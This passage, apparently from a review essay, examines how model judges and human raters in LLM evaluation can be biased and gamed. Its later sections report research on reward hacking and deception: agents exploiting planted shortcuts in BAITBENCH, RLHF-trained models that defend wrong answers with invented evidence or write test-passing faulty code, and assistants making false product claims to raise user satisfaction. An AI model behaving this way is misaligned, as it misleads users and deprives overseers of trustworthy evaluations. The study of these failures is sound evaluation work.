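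This is the opposite of a simple length bias, since the echoing answer is longer and loses. Subtracting the effect of echoing would probably have made the ranking worse, because models that echoed tended to be less accurate, so this superficial flaw helped the judge rank them correctly. Echoing is of little help in ranking leading models, though. On BIG-Bench Hard, it appeared in 98% of answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model, and in none from GPT-4o.

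The range of models also limits the result. Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another model's. When they put such models back in for GSM8K, agreement fell only slightly. Even so, while style is unlikely to lift a tiny model above a frontier one, it could still reorder the top ten on a leaderboard, where a few votes in a hundred are enough to change the ranking.

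Asking the judge which answer was correct may also have mattered. Feuer and colleagues' findings were much less favourable. Model judges' preferences did not correlate with the more concrete measures of quality in SOS-Bench, their large collection of tests. In general preference benchmarks, judges choose the answer that is better overall, so style can influence their choice more. The two results are compatible if judges can recognise correctness when asked about it but don't give it enough weight otherwise.

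Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that they didn't test open-ended tasks or systems trained to win comparisons. Style could plausibly become decisive only where nobody can check the answers, though defenders can reply that this would be odd. With advice or fiction, the judge never has a correct answer to rely on, so every comparison resembles the 58% in which the judge had to go by something else.

### One correction per judge

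A correction for length has to fit the judge that produced the verdicts. *Judging the Judges*, from April 2026, measures how much judges differ in length bias. In its 50 pairs of original and expanded answers, the expanded version was about 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge with no preference scores zero.

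| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 means the shorter answer won only six more comparisons than the longer one, which is weak evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers. The difference between Claude and Llama is much harder to explain by chance. A correction fitted to Llama's verdicts would penalise long answers that Claude had never favoured.

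The same applies to formatting. In LMSYS's data, human voters cared little about headers, bold text and lists once length was controlled for, but four of these five model judges strongly favoured formatted text. Coefficients fitted to human votes are therefore a poor guide to what a model judge rewards.

Better prompting helps with some of this. *Judging the Judges* found that Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench rose from 58% to 69.5% when it combined step-by-step analysis, scoring on set criteria and judging the answers in both orders. None of the strategies tested reduced length bias for all the judges.

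Defenders can rightly reply that AlpacaEval already fits its coefficients to its own judges' verdicts, and Arena to its own voters' choices. But tastes also vary by task. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of LMArena (Arena's name at the time), its operators noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and they went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for that leaderboard while they studied the difference.

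### Features that nobody has measured

A regression can correct only for the features included in it. The original style control counted tokens, headers, bold passages and lists, so a system could still gain from a warm or enthusiastic tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added the number of emojis and a tone rating, which a Gemini model assigned on a scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the regression included these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

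A feature such as tone can also mean different things in different conversations. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. A single coefficient for negative tone can't distinguish requested insults from unprovoked rudeness.

In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that by May, its staff had found two new biases in the votes on these comparisons. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The staff added a variable for each bias and refitted the rankings.

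Defenders say the system is working when someone finds a bias and the operators add it to the statistical model to correct the scores. That is a fair description, and a leaderboard that makes these corrections is better than one that doesn't. But a bias distorts the ranking until somebody notices it, and some exploits aren't matters of style that a regression could capture. For instance, the null model fooled AlpacaEval's judge despite the length correction.

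### Can length be separated from content?

Setting the length term to zero assumes that all of it is bias. Suppose instead that longer answers win partly because they contain useful material. The log-odds of winning (the quantity inside the logistic function) would then be

quality + b × length + c × content

where b is the judge's bias towards length and c is the legitimate reward for content. If the regression includes length but not content, and content rises in step with length at a rate k, the fitted length coefficient will be b + ck. Removing the length term then removes the reward for content too.

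In the earlier example, the length term was 0.7. Suppose 0.2 of that is bias and 0.5 is useful content. Removing only the bias gives a win rate of logistic(0.6), or about 65%, but the correction removes the whole term and gives 52.5%. We can't tell from the verdicts how much of the term is bias, because the raw win rate is 69% either way.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Style control may therefore penalise a model for the reasoning that led it to the right answer.

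Scale AI's correction for loading time raises the same difficulty. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they associate a longer wait with more careful thought. But some slower models do spend more time reasoning. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 in its extended-thinking mode from 2nd place to 7th. That drop was justified if the wait itself impressed users, but not if the extra thinking improved the answers. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped mainly on harder prompts, which were uncommon on its platform, so the wait itself may account for much of the effect.

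A defender can answer that a leaderboard should publish both figures. If longer answers win partly through bias and partly because they contain more useful content, the raw win rate is too high for a wordy system and the corrected one is too low, so the true rate lies between them. This reading is sensible, but the range is often wide. On AlpacaEval, Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were shorter than the baseline's, had a raw win rate of 29.0% and a corrected one of 40.4%. A range that wide can't help rank two models when one beats the other only 51% or 54% of the time.

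Experiments could narrow the range. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run trials that randomly assign the length or formatting of the answers voters see. The expanded pairs in *Judging the Judges* are a small version of this, because the researcher controlled what the extra words contained. They measure one judge's reaction to one kind of filler, and a leaderboard would need such tests across all the kinds of requests it receives.

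### Recovering preferences from inside the judge

Another approach is to look for a better verdict in the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict human preferences from each judge's activations, without changing the judges.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's hardest test was a part of the LLMBar benchmark made up of pairs in which the worse answer looks better. Averaged over 50 open-weight judges and both answer orders, the verdicts matched people's choices only 45.6% of the time. The probes matched them 84.6% of the time. Much of that agreement could have come from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before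 training the probes, and agreement was still 68.6%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 50.7%.

This supports the defenders in one respect, because a judge that gives the wrong verdict may still hold the information needed for the right one. But another of the experiments weakens the case for simple length correction, because it shows that removing a bias does not by itself make a judge better at recognising the better answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram found the direction in the judges' activations that carried length and removed it. The judges' preference for longer answers disappeared, and even reversed slightly, but they agreed with people no more often than before.

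The gains were also large on tests where length strongly predicted the human verdict and small elsewhere. On ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, the best probe agreed with people 63.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% for averaging the two answer orders. On two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time, the probes gave no reliable advantage.

Probes need access to a model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. Training a probe also requires human verdicts, preferably on the kind of request it will be used for, because a probe trained for one set of tasks may not work on another.

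## The view that a double-blind human study is the right check

A model judge's verdicts alone can't show whether an answer won because of its useful content or because of the judge's bias, so supporters of human studies would have people judge the answers too. They argue that if a new system gives better answers, people who don't know which system wrote which answer should also prefer them. If only the model judge prefers them, in their view, readers shouldn't accept the win rate as proof that the answers are better.

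### Who is blind to what

The method comes from clinical trials. Patients who know they are taking a placebo may report less relief, and doctors who hope a drug works may see an improvement that isn't there. Blinding keeps such people from knowing who got which treatment. "Double-blind" usually means that neither the patients nor the researchers know, but authors have used the phrase for many different arrangements. Under CONSORT, the standard guidance on reporting randomised trials, authors should therefore say exactly who was blind, such as the patients, the staff treating them or the people assessing the results.

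In AI papers, too, "double-blind" often means only that the raters don't know which system wrote which answer. The people running the study do know, and they choose the requests, decide which faulty outputs to regenerate, and analyse the results. They may also work for the company that built one of the systems.

### The protocol

Suppose a company's new model beats its old one in 68% of comparisons scored by a model judge. The company could take the following steps to find out whether people agree.

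1. Draw the pairs of answers at random before anyone looks at the verdicts. Otherwise the staff may pick pairs that suit them, perhaps without noticing.
2. Remove the systems' names from the answers, the file names and the page layout. A rater who sees a familiar brand may judge the brand.
3. Randomise which answer appears on the left. If raters favour one side, both systems then benefit equally.
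4. Keep the hypothesis and the model judge's verdicts from the raters. Someone who knows that the study is about padding may go looking for it, and someone who sees a verdict may simply go along with it.
5. Give the key, the list of which system wrote which answer, to a third party who neither runs nor analyses the study. The staff then can't drop an awkward pair because they know whose loss it is.
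6. Have several people judge each pair independently. One rater's carelessness or unusual taste then matters less, and the staff can measure how often the raters agree.
7. Write down the analysis in advance, including the number of pairs, the tie rule and the grounds for excluding a pair. This prevents the staff from trying several analyses and reporting the most flattering one.
8. Open the key last, once the ratings are final and the analysis has run on systems called only "X" and "Y". If the result looks odd, nobody can adjust the analysis to help the preferred system.

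Some decisions can't be blind. Somebody has to choose each system's settings and tools, for example, so the written plan should cover those too.

None of these steps hides the length of an answer. A rater comparing the two replies to the loan question wouldn't know who wrote the 300-word one, but would see that it was longer. Arena's voters tend to prefer longer answers even though they vote blind. Blinding protects a study against favouritism towards a known author, though raters may sometimes recognise a system by its style. The study needs other safeguards against raters' preference for longer answers.

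### Why raters should judge first

Many developers involve people more quickly by showing them the model judge's score and asking them to correct it. The University of New Hampshire blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns against this because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. It cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If developers then use the "corrected" scores to improve the judge, they feed its own mistakes back into it.

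Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, designed their human check to avoid this. Their benchmark has 615 questions from business-school cases, and a model judge marks each answer against a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. Three people experienced in grading such cases assessed the same ten answers. For each one, they wrote their own checklist before seeing the answer, marked the answer against it, and only then saw the automated checklist and score.

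The independent scores matched the automated ones only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.54 and 40% of score pairs within ten percentage points. Yet when the graders saw the automated scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases they preferred the automated score to their own or considered the two equivalent.

A study that asked graders only whether they approved of a score would have reported the 96%. Anchoring may not explain that figure, since a fair-minded grader can accept a score that differs from their own. But approval is much weaker than independent agreement. The evidence is also thin, because the graders scored only ten answers, and did so one at a time instead of comparing two systems.

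Judging first has its own drawbacks. According to the University of New Hampshire post, independent grading is slow, tiring and subject to "criteria drift", in which people change their standards as they see more answers. A practice round can help, if the researchers settle the instructions afterwards and leave the practice pairs out of the results. The post favours having experts list the information that a good answer needs, then having a model check whether each answer contains it. That method suits factual questions better than advice. It could also bring back the problem it is meant to solve, since longer answers tend to cover more of any list.

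### The judge-human gap

The simplest way to detect inflation is to take the new system's win rate according to the model judge and subtract its win rate according to human raters on the same pairs. This difference is called the judge-human gap. In a hypothetical study of 400 pairs without ties, the new system wins 68% of the pairs according to the model judge and 52% according to the human raters, so the gap is 16 percentage points.

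| | Humans prefer new | Humans prefer old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new | 160 | 112 | 272 |
| Judge prefers old | 48 | 80 | 128 |
| Total | 208 | 192 | 400 |

Only the pairs on which the judge and the humans disagree affect the gap. Call the number of pairs where only the judge prefers the new system b, the number where only the humans do c, and the total n. Then

gap = (b − c) / n = (112 − 48) / 400 = 0.16

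or 16 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(160 − 10.24) / 400 ≈ 0.031

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 22 points. If the judge and the humans had been equally favourable to the new system, their 160 disagreements should have split roughly 80 to 80. A split as uneven as 112 to 48 would occur by chance less than once in a million such studies.

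Each pair should count only once in this calculation. If three people judge 400 pairs, their 1,200 verdicts aren't all independent, because the three raters judge the same two answers in each pair. The researchers can take the majority verdict for each pair or average the three verdicts.

Unlike an agreement rate, the gap measures how much the judge's errors favour one system. In the example, the judge and the humans agree on 240 of the 400 pairs, or 60%. If the 160 disagreements had split evenly, agreement would still have been 60%, but the gap would have been zero. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time, as GPT-4 did in Zheng and colleagues' work, could still inflate a system's win rate by 20 points if every disagreement favoured that system. Published checks of model judges usually report agreement, so they often don't show whether the errors favour one kind of system.

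### Why a gap is not proof

The obvious reading of a 16-point gap is that the new system has learned to please the judge. But inattentive raters can produce a gap too. Suppose that the new system really is better in 68% of pairs, and that the raters pick the better answer only 70% of the time. They will choose the new system in

0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.572

or 57% of pairs. An accurate judge would report 68%, so a gap of 11 points would appear although nobody had gamed anything. If raters pick the better answer with probability a, whichever system wrote it, then

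observed win rate = 50% + (2a − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

Random mistakes thus pull every win rate towards 50%. If raters are right 70% of the time (a = 0.7), only two-fifths of the true lead is left. In the example, the humans' win rate was 52%, about 5 points lower than such mistakes would predict, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Inattention could therefore explain most of the gap, or all of it if the raters were right only 56% of the time.

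More raters per pair would help. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. A true win rate of 68% would then appear as 60% with three raters or 62% with five. Adding raters doesn't correct mistakes they share. If they all favour the longer answer, more raters only make the wrong result look more certain, and the gap between their win rate and the judge's may be close to zero because the judge favours length too.

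A control system makes the gap between the judge's win rate and the human one easier to interpret. The control should be a system that nobody has trained, prompted or selected to please this judge. Its win rate with the judge should also be similar to the new system's, because random mistakes by raters shrink large leads by more points than small ones. Suppose both systems score 68% with the judge, and people give the new system 52% and the control 57%. The new system's gap is 16 points and the control's is 11, a difference of 5. If each gap has a margin of error of 6 points, the difference has a margin of about 8.5, so the study provides no good evidence of gaming. If the control's gap had been 2 points, the 14-point difference would have been hard to explain by inattentive raters.

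Length-matched pairs help identify the cause of a gap between the judge and human raters. If the gap nearly disappears when both answers are about equally long, the judge was probably rewarding length, or something that usually comes with it. In Hu and colleagues' study, the judge and the raters almost agreed on matched pairs, but the gaps were already small in ordinary comparisons. The model judge's win rate was 4.2 points higher than the humans' for detailed answers and 5.2 points higher for concise ones. A judge that favored length more than people did should have been harsher than they were on the concise answers. On that evidence, the judge and the raters favored length about equally, so a gap between them could not have revealed that preference.

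Researchers can also test whether the gap grows with the difference in length. They score each pair +1 if only the judge prefers the new system, −1 if only the humans do, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the gap. A regression of the scores on the difference in length estimates how fast the gap grows as the new system's answer gets longer relative to the other answer, and how large the gap would be at equal length.

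In the invented study, the gap might be 6 points among the 200 pairs with the most similar lengths and 26 points among the other 200. The judge might be rewarding length, but the gap would also grow if the longer answers really were better, because an accurate judge would favour them more strongly than inattentive raters did. The researchers should therefore check whether the control system shows the same pattern. Better still, they could add filler to randomly chosen answers, which would make them longer without adding useful content.

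### How many pairs a study needs

Small studies easily miss real differences. Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a preference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the raters prefer the new system in a share p of comparisons, the number of pairs required is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

This comes to about 195 pairs if the true share is 60% and about 780 if it is 55%. It rises to almost 20,000 for 51%, the leader's expected win rate against the runner-up on Arena. A private study can check whether a large lead is real, but it can't determine the order of the models at the top of a leaderboard.

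These numbers count only verdicts with a winner. If raters call four pairs in ten a tie and the analysis leaves ties out, 780 verdicts require 1,300 pairs. The shares also reflect raters' stated preferences, including mistakes that pull the result towards 50%. If raters are right 70% of the time, a system that is truly better in 60% of pairs will win about 54% of them, and detecting that takes about 1,200 pairs. If the system is better in 55% of pairs, it takes about 4,900.

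Expert judgments are expensive. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that expert graders took over an hour per comparison on average. An expert's first grading of a given task took 109 minutes, which the team valued at $86 using median wages. At that price, 780 comparisons would cost about $67,000, compared with about $20 for a run of Arena-Hard-Auto.

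Combining a model judge's verdicts with human ones can give a less precise estimate than using the human verdicts alone. One method has the judge assess thousands of pairs and people assess a few hundred of them, then subtracts the gap between their win rates on the shared pairs from the judge's overall win rate. In the 400-pair example, this gives 68 − 16 = 52%, with a margin of error of at least 6 points. The human verdicts alone gave the same 52% with a margin of 5 points. Including the judge widened the margin because it disagreed with people so often. When win rates are near 50%, this method improves on the human verdicts only if the judge agrees with people more than about 75% of the time. More refined methods avoid losing precision by giving the judge less weight, but they can't gain much from a judge that agrees with people only 60% of the time.

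### Expert comparisons in GDPval

GDPval, one of the most ambitious blind comparisons of AI outputs so far, covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and results in a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar file. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts from the same occupation received the request and background files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional.

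Patwardhan and colleagues generated three outputs per model for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The repetition helps average out luck and individual taste. But a model that misunderstands a task may do so in all three outputs, so the precision of the result depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of comparisons.

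Two experts judging the same output agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win or a loss counting as half an agreement. If two raters are each right with probability a and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 71% therefore corresponds to raters who are right about 82% of the time. Such raters would record a true win rate of 68% as about 62%. This rough estimate ignores ties, and it overstates the raters' accuracy if they share biases. Still, it suggests that a judge-human gap of 5 or 6 points could appear with careful, well-paid professionals and no gaming.

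OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Its agreement with them was lower when it assessed the more capable OpenAI models. The grader was based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect the lower agreement to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. They recommend human experts as the main method and offer the grader as a cheaper approximation.

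The experts ranked a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, first, so favouritism towards OpenAI is an unlikely explanation for the results. Claude matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. The experts evidently rewarded polish even when they didn't know who had produced the work. This is less worrying for a slide deck than for the loan question, because a client will usually want the slides to look good.

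Other experts then reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. Most often they found its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. In 23% of the ratings they thought GPT-5's work was better, and in about 3% they considered it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. A win rate counts all of these as losses. In a blind study that aims to find out what users need, raters should therefore also judge how much better the winner was and whether either answer would do harm.

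### The tie rule in a smaller study

Most teams can't afford a study like that, and the human checks in AI papers are usually much smaller. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (May 2026), Weng, Hu and colleagues compared a small language model before and after training with rewards that came largely from other models. They took 50 requests from each of three benchmarks and gave the 150 pairs of answers, with labels removed, to four model judges and three human raters. The human raters saw the answers in each pair in random order. The model judges saw each pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

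By majority vote, the model judges gave the trained version 95 wins, 35 ties and 20 losses, and the human judges gave it 76 wins, 61 ties and 13 losses. Whether the model judges favoured the trained version more than the humans did depends on how one counts ties.

| Tie rule | Model judges | Human raters | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count wins only | 63.3% | 50.7% | +12.7 |
| Count a tie as half a win | 75.0% | 71.0% | +4.0 |
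| Leave ties out | 82.6% | 85.4% | −2.8 |

A critic of model judges could report the first row and a defender the last, both with correct arithmetic, so anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the verdicts is also choosing the conclusion. The two groups also reached their ties differently. People pressed a button for a tie, whereas some of the model judges' ties came from verdicts that changed when the order of the outputs changed.

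Counting a tie as half a win is probably the fairest choice here, because it uses all 150 pairs and treats the two versions alike. A margin of error for the gap should account for which pairs the two groups disagreed on, which the totals don't show. Treating the groups as independent gives a margin of about 8 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance.

Both groups clearly preferred the trained version, so the improvement did not exist only in the model judges' scores. But the study can't rule out that those scores were modestly inflated. Weng and colleagues present it as a diagnostic check and say it is too small for firm conclusions. The raters were also unpaid non-experts whom the team recruited internally. They didn't know which answer came from which version, but people close to a project may well guess that the researchers hope to see an improvement.

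### When blind raters contradict the judge

A blind check can also show that a model judge is unfit for its task. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested whether language models can write a believable next user message after an assistant's answer. A model judge decided whether each message was a genuine response to the conversation. To check the judge, the team asked AI researchers to make the same decision for packets of 100 conversations, without seeing which model had written the message or what any judge had decided.

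The blind annotators agreed with the original judge, GPT-5.4 nano, only 73.0% of the time. They agreed with a somewhat larger model, GPT-5.4 mini, 90.5% of the time, and Shekkizhar and colleagues switched to it for their published results. The change affected some systems far more than others. On one set of conversations, the share of genuine messages from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 43.0% to 16.1%. It had led on that set with the original judge, and the team warns against treating that lead as reliable.

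On a set of deliberately difficult cases, the human annotators agreed with the largest judge, the full GPT-5.4 model, 77% of the time and with the mini version 87% of the time. Using a stronger judge therefore doesn't remove the need to check it.

This is strong evidence that the first judge was too lenient, especially towards some models. The 90.5% for its replacement may be slightly too high, because the team chose the replacement partly for its agreement with these same annotators. A new set of conversations would have been a fairer test. The task was also a yes-or-no classification rather than a comparison of two answers, so although the result shows what a blind check can find, it doesn't measure how often pairwise judges are wrong.

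In another study, people contradicted two model judges that agreed with each other. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score without solving the real problem. The judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, decided whether each agent had cheated, and they agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs.

The team then collected 31 blind human labels, focusing on difficult cases, especially those where the judges disagreed. Excluding unclear verdicts left 25 cases, and each judge matched the human label in 19 of them. The two judges agreed in 23 of the 25, but in five of those both differed from the human label. Two judges from different companies can evidently make the same mistake, although a single human label can be wrong too.

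Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and describe the exercise as an audit of disagreements, so the judges' 76% accuracy on these cases is not an estimate of their overall accuracy. Even if the 25 cases had been a random sample, the figure would be very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 89%.

A team can look for the judges' mistakes and still estimate their overall accuracy if it samples agreed and disputed runs separately. Suppose people label a random sample of each and find that the judges are right on 95% of the agreed runs, and that a given judge is right on half of the disputed ones. Weighting each result by its share of all runs gives that judge an overall accuracy of 0.936 × 95% + 0.064 × 50%, or about 92%. Shekkizhar and colleagues did something similar by giving their annotators an ordinary packet as well as a difficult one. Agreement with GPT-5.4 mini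 was 94% on the ordinary packet, seven points higher than on the difficult one.

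## The view that human raters can be gamed as well

Blind studies use human judgment as the standard, but some sceptics doubt that they should. Raters who don't know which system wrote an answer may still reward its length, confident tone or tidy layout, as model judges do. So a padded reply to the loan question could win in the human study as easily as in the automated one.

### Mistakes that raters miss

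Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested raters with deliberately wrong answers. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct and others contained factual, spelling or grammatical errors. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The major factual errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

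On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers compared every pair of versions without knowing where the answers came from. Twenty "experts", people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the comparisons. GPT-4 judged the answers too. The verdicts gave these Elo ratings:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
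| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical errors, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

According to the crowd's ratings, a long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one about 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the experts and 21% for GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore did better than the crowd on this comparison, but it was still far from reliable, because it rated the long answer with several minor errors above the short correct one.

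The crowd's ratings are close together, which suggests that many workers guessed or called ties. But guessing alone can't put the wrong answer ahead, so the crowd probably also preferred longer answers. The instructions may have encouraged this, since level of detail was one of the criteria.

A confident tone can also hide mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the text sounded confident. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

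One group's ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with another group's ratings of overall quality. That correlation alone is weak evidence that raters can be gamed, because a good answer may be justifiably assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own marking is better evidence, though the researchers knew what they were hoping to find.

Hosking and colleagues suspected that training makes this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train the language model to score well with a reward model. At the same quality rating, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which was not. This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in many other ways and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

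### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training more directly. They chose tasks with known answers so they could count how often raters approved a wrong answer.

In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The team trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. During training, however, the model earned its reward if the program passed just the two easiest tests. The team chose this rule because people in a pilot study had typically checked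 a program with two or three simple tests.

Human raters then judged outputs from before and after the training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per argument and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

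| Set-up | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena-based reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. People approved more outputs even though correctness barely improved in any of the set-ups.

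Carelessness probably doesn't explain the raters' errors. With the task-specific reward, their error rate rose to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible people.

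The trained reading model had become better at defending wrong answers. Its arguments had fewer contradictions, and its invented evidence was more plausible. One argument about open-access publishing included made-up economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason for agreeing.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test.

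In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled raters much less often than after the original training. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### The dispute over the set-up

Researchers disagree about how much these results show about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but they think bugs in the set-up produced much of this result.

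In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the passage supported it. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of passages that averaged around 5,000. GPT-4o's estimates suggest that between 86% and 89% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to argue well. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

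The programming set-up had milder problems. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters struggled to read.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the Arena-based reward. In the original version, accuracy fell from about 52% to 50% while the reward rose. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

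When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but it can't be the whole reason the original model got slightly worse. A model that stays near chance may also become more persuasive. Only human raters could show whether this happened, and the researchers didn't rerun the human experiments.

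In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, the original team defended the set-up. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people short of time can't check a long text either. They also pointed out that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

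The reply is only partly convincing. A hurried rater can still look up a quotation in the passage, which a reward model can't do if it isn't given the passage. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, but readers would have to notice that the passage isn't among them.

The critique gives no reason to doubt how the team measured the human results. Blind, paid and fairly diligent raters approved more wrong outputs after the training than before it, although the models had never trained on those raters' verdicts. But the claim that this happened under a standard RLHF process does not hold up, and the size of the effect is a poor guide to what ordinary training does. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on the judge-human gap, because the training raised both the reward model's scores and the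 raters' approval, so comparing the two might have revealed very little.

### Satisfaction and misleading language

A rater can also be pleased with an answer because they can't check whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Machine Bullshit*, using a simulated marketplace where a shopper sees only the prices and has to ask an AI assistant about everything else. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for the truth.

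The team compared small Llama models before and after RLHF training aimed at user satisfaction. After the training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction score of five, an increase of 48%. Misleading language also increased, with claims without evidence rising by 55.6% and "paltering", the use of true statements to give a false impression, rising by 57.8%.

The clearest figures are for false claims. When Llama 3 8B had no information about a feature the shopper wanted, it said the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, it said the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards.

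OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the misleading language. In checks with 1,200 and 300 participants, it matched the majority of people in 70% to 90% of cases, but agreement among the participants was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For satisfaction, the paper's main text does not specify whether the "evaluator" was a person or a model.

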